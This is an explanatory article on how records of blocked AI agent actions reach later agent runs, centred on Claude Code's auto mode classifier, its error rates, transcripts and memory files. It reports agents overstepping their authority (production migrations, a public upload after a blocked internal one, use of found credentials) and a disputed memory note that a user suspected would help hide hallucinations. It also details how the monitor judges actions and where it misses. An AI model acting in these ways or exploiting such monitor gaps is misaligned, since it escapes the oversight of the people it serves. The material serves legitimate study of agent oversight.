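# Traces of earlier blocked actions that later runs of an AI agent can read

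## How one run of an agent leaves evidence for the next

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. It reads a task, issues a command, reads the result and chooses the next step. Companies use agents to write and repair software and to operate the servers and databases it runs on. Sometimes a person or a program blocks one of an agent's commands or undoes what it did. The next session starts with no memory of this, but there is often a record in a log, a notes file, the code history or a closed ticket. A later session working on the same project may find that record and infer what happened and why. It may then avoid repeating a mistake, but it may also take a mistaken block for a standing rule, or learn more about how the checks work than the people who set them up intended.

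### Why a run starts with nothing

The harness is the software around the model. It starts the model's sessions and gives it tools, files and permissions. Cloudflare's *Harnesses*, a page for people who build agents, describes it as the loop that builds the prompt, loads memory, handles tool results, saves messages and decides whether the agent should continue or stop. A run, or episode, is one continuous session under a harness. It starts with an empty context window (the text a model can take in at one time) and ends when the session closes.

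The model keeps nothing between runs, or even between requests. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the interface through which programmers reach Claude models is stateless, so the harness sends the whole conversation again with every request. A feature now in beta lets Anthropic's servers hold the conversation instead, but it expires five minutes after the last request. A programmer can also make up Claude's earlier turns. The model's only record of the past is therefore what the harness supplies, and it has no memory of its own to check that record against.

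When a long task fills the context window, many harnesses summarise the older messages and let the same agent carry on, which engineers call compaction. Anthropic contrasts this with a context reset, in which the harness clears the window and starts a fresh agent with a written handoff. Only a reset begins a new run, so a job that looks like a single task to the user may pass through several runs, none with any memory of the others. Anthropic's engineers relied on resets for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tended to wrap up its work early as it neared what it took to be its limit. They dropped resets for Opus 4.5, which mostly did not do this.

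Osmani's *Long-running Agents* repeats Anthropic's comparison of successive agent runs to engineers who work on a software project in shifts, each arriving with no memory of what came before. Agent deployments leave notes between runs, as human shift workers do. Without memory, according to Cloudflare's *Conversation state and memory*, "every conversation starts from zero", and the agent forgets who the user is and what it was doing. In *Always-On Agents*, a survey of 435 works, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) argue that stored state saves an agent from repeating work and lets it adapt to a user or a body of code without retraining. Besides memory files, the state they count as carrying over includes permissions, audit records, lists of open tasks, and effects on the outside world that someone can still trace to the agent. Most of these exist for purposes other than informing a later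 run.

### Interventions and traces

An intervention is any act by a person or program that stops, undoes or corrects what an agent did or tried to do, such as a developer refusing a command or an engineer reversing a change the next day. Interventions increasingly come from monitors, which are programs (often other models) that judge an agent's actions and may flag or block them. A monitor's judgement on a single action is a verdict. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a monitor for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. When Codex requests permission to act outside its sandbox, the restricted environment in which it normally works, a second agent reviews the request, approves or denies it, and returns a rationale.

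Denials look rare when counted by action but much more common when counted by session. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot from inside OpenAI, in which 720 of 10,000 actions went to the reviewer, which denied 7. At the software company Gusto, about 10% of sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, included a denial, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The two figures come from different products but are roughly consistent. If denials were spread evenly across actions at OpenAI's rate, a session of 150 actions would have about a one in ten chance of containing one.

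Some of these verdicts are wrong, so a later run that reads about a block cannot assume that the block was right. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a false positive rate of 0.4% on real traffic from the company's own staff, which means that the monitor mistakenly flagged or blocked 40 in every 10,000 harmless actions.

A trace is a stored record from which a later run could learn that an intervention took place. It is explicit if it describes the intervention in words, as a saved denial message does, and indirect if the reader has to infer the intervention. A code change that is exactly reversed an hour later, without comment, is an indirect trace. Something evidently went wrong, but the cause could be a dangerous command, a failed test or a manager's change of mind. A settings file can also be an indirect trace. Claude Code's users can answer a permission prompt by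 blocking file reads outside the project from then on, and the tool saves that answer as a setting for every later session. A new run that encounters the restriction can tell that these reads are forbidden, but not why someone forbade them.

Feedback within a run is easy to confuse with a trace. When a monitor denies an action, the harness usually returns the denial to the agent, which can then try something else. In the OpenAI snapshot, Codex found a safer route after 4 of the 7 denials and stopped to ask the user after the other 3. All of this happens inside one context window. The denial becomes a trace only if a person or program stores it where another run could read it.

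The other mechanism is training, which changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Training on a corrected mistake can shift the behaviour of every later run of that model, for every customer, and leaves no passage that anyone could find and delete. A trace doesn't change the weights. It affects only the runs that read it, and its effect ends when the record is deleted. The same file can be both a trace and training data, since some users allow Anthropic to train on their sessions, but the mechanisms are separate, and evidence about one is weak evidence about the other.

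### From Monday's block to Tuesday's run

Suppose that on Monday a developer asks an agent to finish a new feature for an online shop. The feature needs an extra column in the customer database, so the agent writes a migration, a script that changes the structure of a database. It tries to apply the script to production, the live system that customers use, when it should have used a test copy, and it is blocked. On Tuesday a new run receives the same task. Anthropic's internal incident log includes real attempts to run migrations against a production database, and Anthropic now lists production migrations among the actions that Claude Code blocks by default.

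A monitor may have denied Monday's agent's command before it ran, or the developer may have interrupted it. The migration may also have gone through, and an engineer reversed it that evening. Or no one may have judged the action at all. Claude Code denies an action when its server returns no verdict, for instance because the check timed out. In Codex, OpenAI reports timeouts separately from denials and tells the agent that a timeout alone does not prove an action unsafe. If the record shows only that the command did not run, a later agent cannot tell whether the action was judged unsafe or never judged.

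Next, something has to record the event. The harness may record it in its session log, the agent may add a line to its notes, the developer may comment on the ticket, and the database may keep its own audit log. These records differ in what they contain. A monitor's output can include the rule that the command broke, whereas a database log might show only that one script added a column and another removed it. Records can also become outdated. If the agent noted "migration applied" on Monday afternoon and the engineer reversed the migration that evening, the note is now false, because reversing an action doesn't correct what the agent wrote about it. Researchers have paid little attention to this problem. In the survey by Ding and colleagues, the share of each year's works that deal with rolling back stored state rose from zero but remained under 10%.

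The record has to last until the next run. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes an early version of the company's hosted agent service that kept the session log in the same container as the agent, so the log was lost if the container failed. The engineers moved the log outside the container, where a restarted harness can read it and resume from the last event. Records can also be deleted on purpose. According to Anthropic, Claude Code deletes old transcripts, the saved records of runs with their messages, tool calls and results, after a set period, but leaves the agent's memory files in place until someone edits or deletes them.

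A record can affect a later run only if that run reads it. The harness loads some records into the context window at the start of every run, whatever the task. Others sit in a store that the agent has to search or a file that it has to open. Cloudflare's developer tools support both approaches. Short notes stay in the prompt on every turn, while a large body of material is represented there only by a summary, such as the number of entries in the index, and the agent retrieves material as needed. If a note about Monday's blocked migration loads automatically, Tuesday's run has it before choosing its first step. A run would find the same note in a searchable archive only if something prompted it to look, and a task description identical to Monday's gives it no particular reason to.

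Finally, a later run has to interpret the record it finds. Suppose Tuesday's run finds a line recording that the production migration was denied. The denial could reflect a permanent ban on production migrations, a fault in Monday's script, a missing approval that the developer would happily give, a false positive or a timeout. The run should leave production alone if there is a ban, ask if only an approval was missing, and repair and test the script if the script was at fault. Ding and colleagues observe that a stored record's authority, scope and freshness date from when it was written, and that agents rarely re-examine them. An agent can also read too much into a record of permission. A Codex user can override a denial, but the override covers only one retry of that exact action in the same context. A later run that found "user approved the migration" in an old log would be wrong to treat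 it as general consent.

Codex's documentation describes the whole path from a blocked action to a later run that reads about it, all within a single product. The reviewer denies an action and gives its rationale, the harness keeps transcripts of these reviews on the user's disk by default, and OpenAI suggests that users ask Codex to analyse that past traffic before they change their policies. In this case a person asks for the transcripts to be read, whereas a run that went through old logs during an unrelated task would read the same files without anyone having decided that it should.

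### Three questions to ask of a store

Whether a recorded event can inform a later run depends on how long the store keeps the record, whether the agent can read it, and whether it includes the reason for the intervention.

The answers to the three questions are independent of one another. An audit log that a company keeps for seven years, with a full explanation of every block, is not a trace for a run that lacks permission to open it. A bare reversal in the code history may stay readable for as long as the project exists without recording the cause. A transcript may contain the monitor's complete rationale, but it is useful only until the harness deletes it. Ding and colleagues use a longer list of properties for stored state, which includes where a record came from and whether anyone can revise it. Those properties affect how far a run should trust what it reads, while the three questions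 concern what reaches the run.

Whether a later run can read a store also depends on which agent gets the task. GitHub (2026), the code-hosting service, lets users assign an issue (an entry in a project's list of bugs and requests) to Claude, Codex, its own Copilot or all three, and documents how these agents take up an existing issue and open a pull request, a proposed change for others to review. One run may therefore use Claude and the next Codex. Each vendor keeps its agent's notes in a separate place. Claude Code's automatic memory is private to one machine, so even a Claude run started in the cloud would begin without it. Codex can distil earlier sessions into memory files that include "known pitfalls", but these files go into Codex's own folder, and OpenAI's *Memories* describes the feature as off by default.

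Records that belong to the project are available to more agents, because any agent with access to the repository can read the code's history and the instruction files kept beside the code. Claude Code can now load AGENTS.md, a file that many projects wrote for other vendors' tools. If the developer had added "never run migrations against production" to that file on Monday evening, Tuesday's agent would probably start with that sentence in its context window, whichever company made the agent. It might see no sign that an earlier agent was the reason for the rule.

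## Blocked actions and saved transcripts in Claude Code

Anthropic has published how Claude Code's monitor works, how often it errs and where the harness keeps its records, which makes Claude Code a good product for tracing a blocked action from the monitor's verdict to a later reader. Before the monitor was available, developers either approved risky commands one at a time or switched the prompts off. Anthropic found that developers accepted 93% of the prompts and that people pay less attention to prompts when they see many of them. The monitor runs in a setting called auto mode, where a second model, the classifier, decides whether to allow a command in the developer's place.

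### How auto mode judges an action

Many actions never reach the classifier. The agent can read and search files without a check. It can also edit most files inside the project unchecked, because the developer can review those edits in version control. The classifier checks most other actions, such as shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services.

The classifier works in two stages. In the first, it is told to err on the side of blocking, reads the session so far, and outputs a single token, yes to block or no to allow. If the answer is no, the command runs. If the answer is yes, the classifier reads the same input again, but the final instruction now asks it to reason carefully before deciding. This second stage clears most of the false positives from the first. It runs only on flagged actions, so the classifier rarely has to generate the longer reasoning.

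Anthropic's engineers remove the agent's prose from the classifier's input so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. They also remove tool results, because a file or web page may contain planted instructions. The remaining input is the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and, according to Anthropic's current documentation, the project's CLAUDE.md instruction file. The classifier checks the proposed action against rules on matters such as production deploys and mass deletion, then considers whether the user authorised it.

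The standard for authorisation is strict. In Anthropic's example, a request to "clean up the repo" does not authorise a force push, which overwrites the shared history of a repository, but a direct request to force-push a branch does. A few rules hold whatever the user says, including the rule against sending code or secrets to outsiders.

Many denials therefore depend as much on what the user had said by that point as on the command. In the online shop example, the classifier might have denied Monday's migration only because the developer had asked for a feature and never mentioned the production database. If the developer names that migration on Tuesday, the classifier may allow the same command.

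### What the agent receives after a block

The agent receives a denial as a tool result, in place of the command's output. The denial contains a reason and an instruction to treat the boundary in good faith by finding a safer path and not trying to get around the block. In one case inside Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode denied this and asked the user what to do next.

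The reason given for a block has varied between versions. An earlier edition of Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* says that from version 2.1.208 most sessions showed only the fixed text "Blocked by classifier", because the classifier scored each action for severity and wrote no explanation. According to the current edition, the reason usually names the rule that the action matched, such as "Production Deploy". The rule's name is more useful to a later reader than the fixed text, but it doesn't show which part of the command matched or what the user could have said to clear the block. When the classifier reaches no verdict, Claude Code uses different wording, for instance saying that its check "had no usable answer", so a careful reader can distinguish a judgement from a failed check.

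If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Any allowed action resets the count of consecutive blocks, according to an earlier edition of Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. Some runs have no user interface, so there is nobody to ask. Anthropic's engineers wrote in March 2026 that Claude Code ended such runs at the limit. According to Anthropic's current documentation, Claude Code instead refuses the action and lets the run continue. An unattended run could now leave a transcript with well over twenty denials that nobody saw at the time.

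### How often the classifier is wrong

Anthropic reported error rates in March 2026 on three sets of actions.

| | False positives (10,000 real tool calls) | Misses (52 real overeager actions) | Misses (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

In an overeager action, the agent pursues the user's goal but goes further than the user authorised, for example by using a credential it happened to find. The 52 examples came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The synthetic cases were attempts to send data out of the company, many of them disguised.

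The second stage removes about 95% of the false positives but more than doubles the misses on real overeager actions. In most of the misses that the engineers examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent, such as taking "Clean up the PR" to authorise a force push. The 17% miss rate is a rough figure based on about nine misses in a sample of 52, and the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

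In August 2026 Anthropic compared the classifier with people. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They worked in a test environment with none of their own code at risk, which may have made them more careless than developers usually are.

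Real sessions showed a smaller difference in the same direction. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety pipeline flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a production-level harm the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. These percentages do not apply to ordinary use, where most sessions are not flagged. Anthropic also worked with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, which inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. The classifier's miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic gave it more context about the environment it was protecting.

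The August post has no new false positive rate, so the March figure of 0.4% is still the one to use. The post also announces a change that makes false alarms matter more. Auto mode began as a research preview on the Team plan, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, and on August 14 it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. From version 2.1.283, it is the built-in starting mode for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor more generally. Refusals in recent transcripts are therefore more likely to come from the classifier than those in older ones, which usually came from a person who had at least been shown the command.

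### How many stored denials are false alarms

Even a low false positive rate can produce mostly false alarms if dangerous actions are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 action in 1,000 is overeager. Then 10,000 actions include 10 overeager ones and 9,990 harmless ones. With a 17% miss rate and a 0.4% false positive rate, the classifier blocks about 8 of the overeager actions and about 40 of the harmless ones. About five in six of the denials in the transcripts are then false alarms.

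In general, if p is the share of actions that are overeager, m the miss rate and f the false positive rate, the share of denials that are correct is

p(1 − m) / (p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f).

The result depends heavily on p, which Anthropic has not reported. If 1 action in 100 were overeager, there would be about 83 correct denials to 40 false ones, and a later reader would usually be right to believe a denial. At 1 in 10,000, there would be about one correct denial to 40 false ones. The two are equally common when about 1 action in 200 is overeager. Uncertainty about the miss rate matters much less. Even if the classifier caught all ten overeager actions in the first example, four in five recorded denials would be false.

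The five-in-six figure also doesn't carry over to other products. In the snapshot from inside OpenAI, the reviewer denied only 7 of 10,000 actions, so it cannot have made 40 false denials. A company could estimate its own figure by having people label a sample of its stored denials.

A later run that assumes every denial reflects a real rule could infer rules that nobody made. By default, the classifier trusts only the working directory and the repository's configured remotes, which are the servers it pushes code to. It may therefore block an upload to the company's own storage until someone adds that storage to the settings. A run that reads about the block might conclude that the company forbids such uploads, and leave the task unfinished or choose a worse method. This could continue even after an administrator corrects the settings, because the old transcript would still contain the denial.

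Repeated denials make this error easier to make. Anthropic tells users that repeated denials for one destination usually mean that the classifier lacks context. Five denied uploads to the same place may therefore all result from the same mistake, even though they look like strong evidence of a ban.

The actions that ran can also mislead. In the illustration, about two of the ten overeager actions got past the classifier and left no record of a denial. A later run would find them among thousands of ordinary commands, where they would look like accepted practice.

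The agent should also take denials seriously, even though most are false. According to Anthropic, a false positive usually means one retry for the agent, whereas a repeated deletion in a production database may be impossible to undo. When there is a one in six chance that a denial was correct, checking with the user is a small inconvenience compared with the risk of such a deletion.

The lines after a denial often help to show whether the user wanted the blocked action. A user who disagrees with the classifier can open a list of recently denied actions and mark one for retry, and Claude Code then sends the agent a message that it may try again. A reader who sees only the denial won't know that the user wanted the action after all.

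### Where Claude Code keeps transcripts

Claude Code writes each message, tool use and tool result to a plaintext file on the user's machine during the session. Anthropic says the file is kept so that users can rewind and resume sessions. A denial reaches the agent as a tool result, so the file should contain it alongside the blocked command. According to Anthropic's changelog, since October 14, 2026 the file has also recorded the system prompt and the tools sent with each request, so a reader can see much of what the agent had been told when it tried the command.

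According to Anthropic's *Manage sessions*, Claude Code stores these files in the .claude folder of the user's home directory, with a subfolder for each project. It deletes them after 30 days by default, but users can set a different period of at least one day or turn off saving. If a user started or last continued a session in Claude Desktop or Cowork, two other Anthropic products, Claude Code keeps the transcript indefinitely unless someone sets a limit or certain company settings apply. A denial from Monday's run would normally be available for a month, but it could remain for years if the developer had been working in the desktop app.

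The files are not encrypted, and Anthropic warns that only the operating system's file permissions protect them. They are also stored locally, so a colleague's agent on another computer could not read about Monday's block unless someone had copied the file or the developer had mentioned the block elsewhere.

### Whether a later run can open them

Claude Code does not automatically load old transcripts into a new session. The simplest way for a user to bring one back is to resume the old session, which reloads its messages, tool calls and results, including any denials. If the session was compacted, Claude Code loads the latest summary and any messages the summary did not replace, so an early denial is included only if the summary mentions it. Tuesday's run in the example, however, is a new session rather than a resumed one.

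A new run can read the transcript file directly. According to Anthropic's current documentation, auto mode blocks the agent from writing to session transcripts but not from reading them. The files are normally outside the project folder, so in an interactive session the first attempt to open one with the file tools brings up a prompt, unless the user has already agreed to such reads. Unattended and background sessions show no prompt. If the user has blocked reads outside the project through the setting described earlier, the file tools can't open the transcripts there.

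By default, then, a new run usually lacks a reason to look at earlier transcripts rather than access to them. Since October 2026, a Claude Code feature has made such a reason more likely. When a user on a Pro or Max plan returns to an inactive conversation that would take a lot of tokens to resume, Claude Code offers to start a new one, in which Claude can look up the previous conversation if the user refers to it. If a developer accepted that offer on Tuesday and asked the agent to finish yesterday's migration, the request would point the agent to the transcript containing the denial.

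Suppose the agent also found, in the same file, a message from the developer approving the migration. The agent might treat this as permission, but the classifier would not receive the old message, because Claude Code leaves read-only lookups and tool results out of the requests it sends for review. The classifier would receive Tuesday's messages and a production migration that none of them had authorised. It would probably deny the migration again, though the 17% miss rate applies here too.

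Auto mode's default rules also block the agent from putting material from a transcript into a commit, a pull request or a public paste unless the user has named both the source and the destination. The rules apply to private repositories too. They do not prevent a run from acting on what it has read or from writing a lesson in its own notes, which later runs may load without being asked.

### Tools built for reading past sessions

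Other developers have given agents more direct access to past sessions. Docker's *Session Context Tool* describes two read-only tools for Docker Agent, the company's software for running agents. One lists earlier sessions with their titles, dates and message counts. The other returns the transcript of a chosen session or the most recent one. If the transcript is too long, the tool drops the oldest messages and notes how many are missing. This suits an agent continuing unfinished work, but if a monitor blocked the agent early in a long session and the agent then found another way to proceed, a later run may see the second method without the block that led to it.

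In March 2026, Agno, which makes a framework for building agents, replaced a single search with two steps. According to Agno's *Improve session recall accuracy* (2026), the agent first receives short previews from up to 20 recent sessions by default, then fetches the full conversation from one that looks relevant. The second step would recover a denial together with whatever the user said about it. But the agent chooses which conversation to fetch from the previews, which may not mention the denial. Agno also restricts the search to one user's sessions, so a colleague's agent avoids false alarms from that user's history but also misses correct denials that could have warned it.

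Searching the text of the transcripts is a better way to find a particular block. OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own machines, has one tool that returns matching excerpts from past sessions and another that reads a whole session. A search for "production migration" would probably find Monday's denial. But an agent that read only the excerpt could miss the user's decision, a few messages later, to allow the action.

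A third-party add-on for Claude Code, listed in Tessl's *Session Historian* with a security rating of "Risky", searches the saved transcripts when a user asks what happened before. It returns the user's messages word for word and summarises the agent's actions. A denial is not a user message, so it reaches the new run only if the summary includes it. The add-on keeps its summaries in a separate folder, where they may outlast the original transcripts.

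Claude Code has a command that uses past sessions to correct the classifier's settings, so a later agent doesn't have to interpret old denials. The command collects the hosts, storage locations and command names from commands Claude ran in recent sessions, leaves out the user's messages, and drafts a description of the company's systems for the classifier. Claude Code offers the command when auto mode has blocked several actions and no such description exists. If the user accepts the draft, the classifier can use that context from then on, and later runs may avoid the same false alarm.

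## Memory files and progress notes that agents write for later runs

A short note about a denial is much more likely than a saved transcript to reach the next run, because harnesses load such notes at the start of a session or tell the agent to read them first. But the agent usually writes the note itself, deciding whether to record the denial, which details to keep and what lesson to draw, so a later run gets an earlier run's interpretation of what happened.

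### Where Claude Code keeps its own notes

Every Claude Code session loads CLAUDE.md, which developers write, and notes that Claude writes itself through a feature called auto memory. Anthropic launched auto memory in February 2026. Before that, users had to log such information themselves or have a command generate a CLAUDE.md file, according to The Decoder's *Claude Code now remembers your fixes, your preferences, and your project quirks*.

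Each repository has its own memory folder on the user's machine, inside the same .claude directory as the transcripts. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the folder contains an index called MEMORY.md and a topic file for each memory, with a name such as feedback_testing.md. At the start of every conversation, Claude Code loads the first 200 lines of the index or the first 25 KB, whichever comes first. It doesn't load the topic files, which Claude opens with its ordinary file tools when it needs them.

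An index that reached both limits at once would average about 125 characters a line, or roughly twenty words. A line of that length can hold "never run migrations against the production database" but not much about why the rule was written. A later run may therefore start with the rule in its context window and learn the reason only if it opens the topic file.

Claude Code checks the size of the index whenever Claude writes to it. If the file is near a limit, Claude Code reminds Claude to move detail into topic files and to merge or drop stale entries. If it is over a limit, the write still succeeds, but Claude Code returns an error and requests a rewrite, because the next session will not load the excess. An agent tidying its notes can therefore remove a record of an intervention without any person deciding to remove it.

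Anthropic's account of the feature has changed since the June 2026 edition of Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*.

| | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What Claude saves | Build commands, debugging insights, architecture notes, code style, workflow habits | Facts about the user, corrections and confirmed approaches, project decisions, where to find outside information |
| What Claude leaves out | No exclusions listed | Anything it can derive from the code, including debugging fixes, and anything already in CLAUDE.md |
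| Layout | An index with optional topic files | An index and one topic file per memory |
| Date of a note | Not mentioned | Claude Code records when Claude last wrote the file |
| Default | On | On in local sessions, off in most self-hosted environments |

The new categories affect which interventions Claude records. A correction from the user has its own category, feedback, but a denial from the classifier does not. Claude might save a denial as a project decision or not save it at all. It also omits project decisions that it could work out from the git history, so it has little reason to note that an engineer reversed Monday's migration if the reversal is recorded there. If Monday's script failed because of a bug, the fix is now on the list of things to omit, although The Decoder had presented remembered fixes as a main benefit of the feature at launch.

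The notes are plain text, so users can read, edit or delete them at any time. The /memory command opens the folder and has a switch that turns auto memory off. A project setting or an environment variable can also turn it off. In background sessions and sessions started by another Claude Code session, the switch can turn auto memory off but not back on.

Some agents start without the notes even when the feature is on. Claude Code does not load the main conversation's memory into subagents, which are helpers that a session starts for part of a task, unless the subagent is a fork that inherits the whole conversation. If Tuesday's agent had read a note about the ban on production migrations and handed the database work to an ordinary subagent, the subagent would know about the ban only if the agent passed it on.

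### How a correction becomes a stored rule

Suppose the developer interrupts Monday's agent and types, "Use the test copy. Don't run migrations on production until the release is out." Claude judges whether the instruction would be useful in a future conversation. If it decides so, it writes a feedback topic file and adds a line to the index, and Claude Code records the time. On Tuesday, the index line is in the context window before the agent takes its first step.

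Claude can save a memory without anyone approving its wording. The interface shows a message such as "Saved 2 memories", and a developer who does not open the files will not know what Claude wrote. In this example, the developer banned production migrations only until the release. If Claude recorded that as "never run migrations on production", the ban would remain in the file after the release, and Tuesday's agent would have to find Monday's transcript to notice the mistake.

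The stored rule is also only advice. Anthropic describes both auto memory and CLAUDE.md as context that Claude tries to follow. It tells developers who want to block an action whatever Claude decides to use a hook, which is a script that the harness runs at a fixed point, such as before a tool call. Anthropic suggests adding a rule to CLAUDE.md when Claude makes the same mistake a second time or when a developer retypes last session's correction. A rule in CLAUDE.md reaches the whole team and the auto mode classifier, which receives the file with each request. Anthropic does not list auto memory among the classifier's inputs, so a note in auto memory would guide the agent but probably not the classifier.

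Claude Code removes certain comments from CLAUDE.md before loading it, and Anthropic suggests using them for notes to human maintainers. A developer could write the ban as an instruction and put "added after an agent tried this on Monday" in a comment, so that later runs load the ban but not the comment. This separation is weak, though, because an agent that opens CLAUDE.md with its file-reading tool also sees the comments.

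Withdrawing a rule takes more care than adding one. If the developer allows production migrations again and updates CLAUDE.md, the old ban may remain in auto memory. Anthropic warns that Claude may choose arbitrarily between contradictory instructions in CLAUDE.md files, and it could plausibly do the same when CLAUDE.md conflicts with a memory. The recorded time helps a reader tell which of two notes is older, but it is the time of the last write, so an old note looks recent after an agent rewords it. Claude Code can audit instruction files for outdated or conflicting content, but by default it does not check auto memory.

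### The note that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote after a correction

In May 2026, a Claude Code user reported that Claude had saved a correction to memory that looked to them like preparation to deceive them. They had asked Claude Opus 4.7 about roughly 100 pages of technical documentation and got a long answer that contradicted what they knew of the documents. They pointed out some of the errors and asked the model to stop hallucinating. Claude acknowledged the mistakes, wrote a memory unprompted, and told the user it had saved the feedback. The user opened the file, concluded that most of it was about getting past their ability to detect nonsense, deleted it, and ended the session. They called this the most misaligned behaviour they had experienced from any frontier model.

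The file had a name beginning with "feedback", a title and a short description. Its body opened with a rule: report only what the documents support, flag any inference, and admit ignorance when uncertain. A part headed "Why" quoted the user's complaint and listed six specific fabrications from the session. A part headed "How to apply" contained five instructions for later runs:

1. Separate citations from interpretation, and label the interpretation.
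2. Leave out practical recipes and syntheses unless the user asks for them.
3. Before writing a formula, a mechanism or a number, find it in the source or admit not knowing.
4. Prefer brevity and honest uncertainty to confident, pleasant prose, which misleads this user.
5. After a correction, ask the user to point out any other errors instead of guessing at them.

Some of this fits the user's suspicion. The description ended with the remark that the user "has a sixth sense for hallucination patterns", and the "Why" part added that this user takes polite, confident phrasing as a sign of hallucination. These remarks don't help an agent read a document correctly, but they could help it write a wrong answer in less polished prose that this user would be slower to question. The fifth instruction is also poor, because an agent that waits for the user to find the remaining errors will leave any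 that the user misses. That instruction has an innocent explanation, however, since an agent that guesses at its own errors may invent some.

Most of the file fits the other reading, that Claude was writing itself an honest reminder to stop making things up. The first and third instructions would make errors in a later run less common and easier to catch, because a user can check a page reference. An agent that wanted to hide its fabrications would have little reason to list six of them in a plain text file and then tell the user it had saved the file.

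Someone who replied to the report argued that the note turned the user's own remarks into instructions, since the user had called the polite tone a warning sign and had invited Claude to admit uncertainty so that they could work through it together. The same person was still modestly concerned that Claude had written a memory nobody asked for. But auto memory is on by default and exists partly to save corrections, so writing the memory was normal behavior for the feature.

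The user largely withdrew the accusation, saying they had probably been too paranoid and should not have concluded that the model was acting in bad faith. They added that Opus is nearly always polite, so politeness is not really evidence of hallucination. They said the main warning signs had been the factual errors, which Claude had cut when it quoted the complaint.

The cut in the quotation is the clearest fault in the note. The quotation keeps the user's remark about tone but omits the errors that prompted the complaint, although the six fabrications appear further down. A later run would conclude that this user distrusts smooth prose, when the user mainly distrusted false statements.

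The wording alone doesn't show which reading is right, but an experiment could show what such a note does. A researcher could put the same questions about documents with known answers to runs with and without the note, then count false statements and rate the tone separately. False statements would fall if the note worked as an honest reminder, whereas only the tone would change if it worked as camouflage. Nobody has reported such a test of this note, which the user deleted at once. The note could work as camouflage even if Claude wrote it in good faith, because it describes how the user notices errors. A note that listed the six fabrications and the rule about citations, but left out how the user catches errors, would have kept most of the useful lesson without that risk.

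### Progress files for long tasks

A memory like this one is about a user and stays on that user's machine, whereas a progress file is about a project and lets one run continue another's work. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents*, an engineering post from November 2025, reports that without such a file, even Claude Opus 4.5, running over many context windows, failed to build a production-quality web app from a single high-level prompt. Often the agent tried to do everything at once, ran out of context partway through a feature, and had to guess in the next session what had happened. Later in a project, the agent would start a new session, see that much of the app worked, and declare the job done.

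In the engineers' solution, the first run has a different job from the rest. It writes an environment setup script, a log called claude-progress.txt and a list of required features, and makes a first commit to git, the version control system. For a copy of Anthropic's claude.ai site, the list had more than 200 features, all initially marked as failing. Every later run makes some progress and leaves an update. According to AI Engineer (2026), which runs conferences for developers, each of these runs begins by reading the progress file, and the feature list is in JSON, a structured format, because models are less likely to overwrite it.

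This feature list has no field for marking something as off limits. Each entry has a category, a description, steps for testing the feature, and a true-or-false field for whether the feature works. If a monitor blocked the migration that a feature needed, that last field would stay false, as it would for a feature nobody had started. Tuesday's run could then pick up the migration as ordinary unfinished work. Only the progress log has room for the reason, and Tuesday's run would find it there only if Monday's agent wrote it down before its session ended.

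*Long-running Claude for scientific computing* (Mishra-Sharma, 2026) recommends that an agent's progress file include failed approaches and why they failed, because otherwise "successive sessions will re-attempt the same dead ends". Mishra-Sharma, a researcher at Anthropic, had Claude Opus 4.6 write a program that predicts the statistical properties of the afterglow of the Big Bang, and Claude kept a progress file as lab notes. In his sample entry, the agent tries one numerical method, finds that the equations are too stiff for it and switches to another.

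Over a few days, Claude's program came within one percent of the results of an established reference program. Mishra-Sharma did not compare this with a project whose notes left out failures, so the advice rests on experience rather than a measured effect. Such notes are also limited because an agent can record only the failures it has noticed. For a while Claude tested the program at only one set of physical parameters, so a later run could not have learned about errors at other parameters from any accuracy figures logged in that period.

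A format designed for technical failures is a poor fit for blocked actions. "The system is too stiff for this method" is a fact about some equations that any later run can easily retest. But if a note says "The production migration was denied", it records a decision by a person or a monitor. That decision may have been wrong or may since have changed, but a run cannot safely test it by trying again. If an agent lists both notes under failed approaches, a later run may treat the denial as another technical obstacle and look for another method, when it should ask whether the action is allowed at all. A separate heading for refused actions, listing who or what refused each one, would make the difference clear.

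### Notes that parallel sessions share

A progress file passes work from one run to the next. Many developers now run several sessions at once, and these can repeat each other's mistakes on the same afternoon. Anthropic's *Parallel sessions and subagents*, a lesson for engineers, describes parallel sessions as having no information about one another and sharing only the engineer. Each works in its own worktree, a separate working copy of the same repository.

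That description is slightly too strong for Claude Code on one machine because, according to Anthropic's documentation, all worktrees of a repository share one memory folder. If one session writes a note about a denied migration, sessions that start later load the new index line. A session that was already running loaded the older index, so it would miss the note unless it happened to reread the file.

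Gregory Havenga, an engineer at the software development platform GitLab, built a store meant to close this kind of gap. *From chaos to context* describes his agents, which work in separate worktrees and claim tasks so that no two do the same one. A shared memory combines what local sessions have learned with GitLab's wider record of a company's software development, and brings up relevant decisions, blockers and conventions. Havenga explained on a GitLab developer broadcast that a background process stores past decisions and that a hybrid search, which typically matches both words and meaning, retrieves them.

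The system also adds relevant entries to an agent's context before the agent asks, and Havenga found that this reduced the need for explicit searches. For traces of interventions, adding entries automatically matters more than search quality, because software that compares the new task with stored entries could show the agent Monday's denial even if the agent never searches for it.

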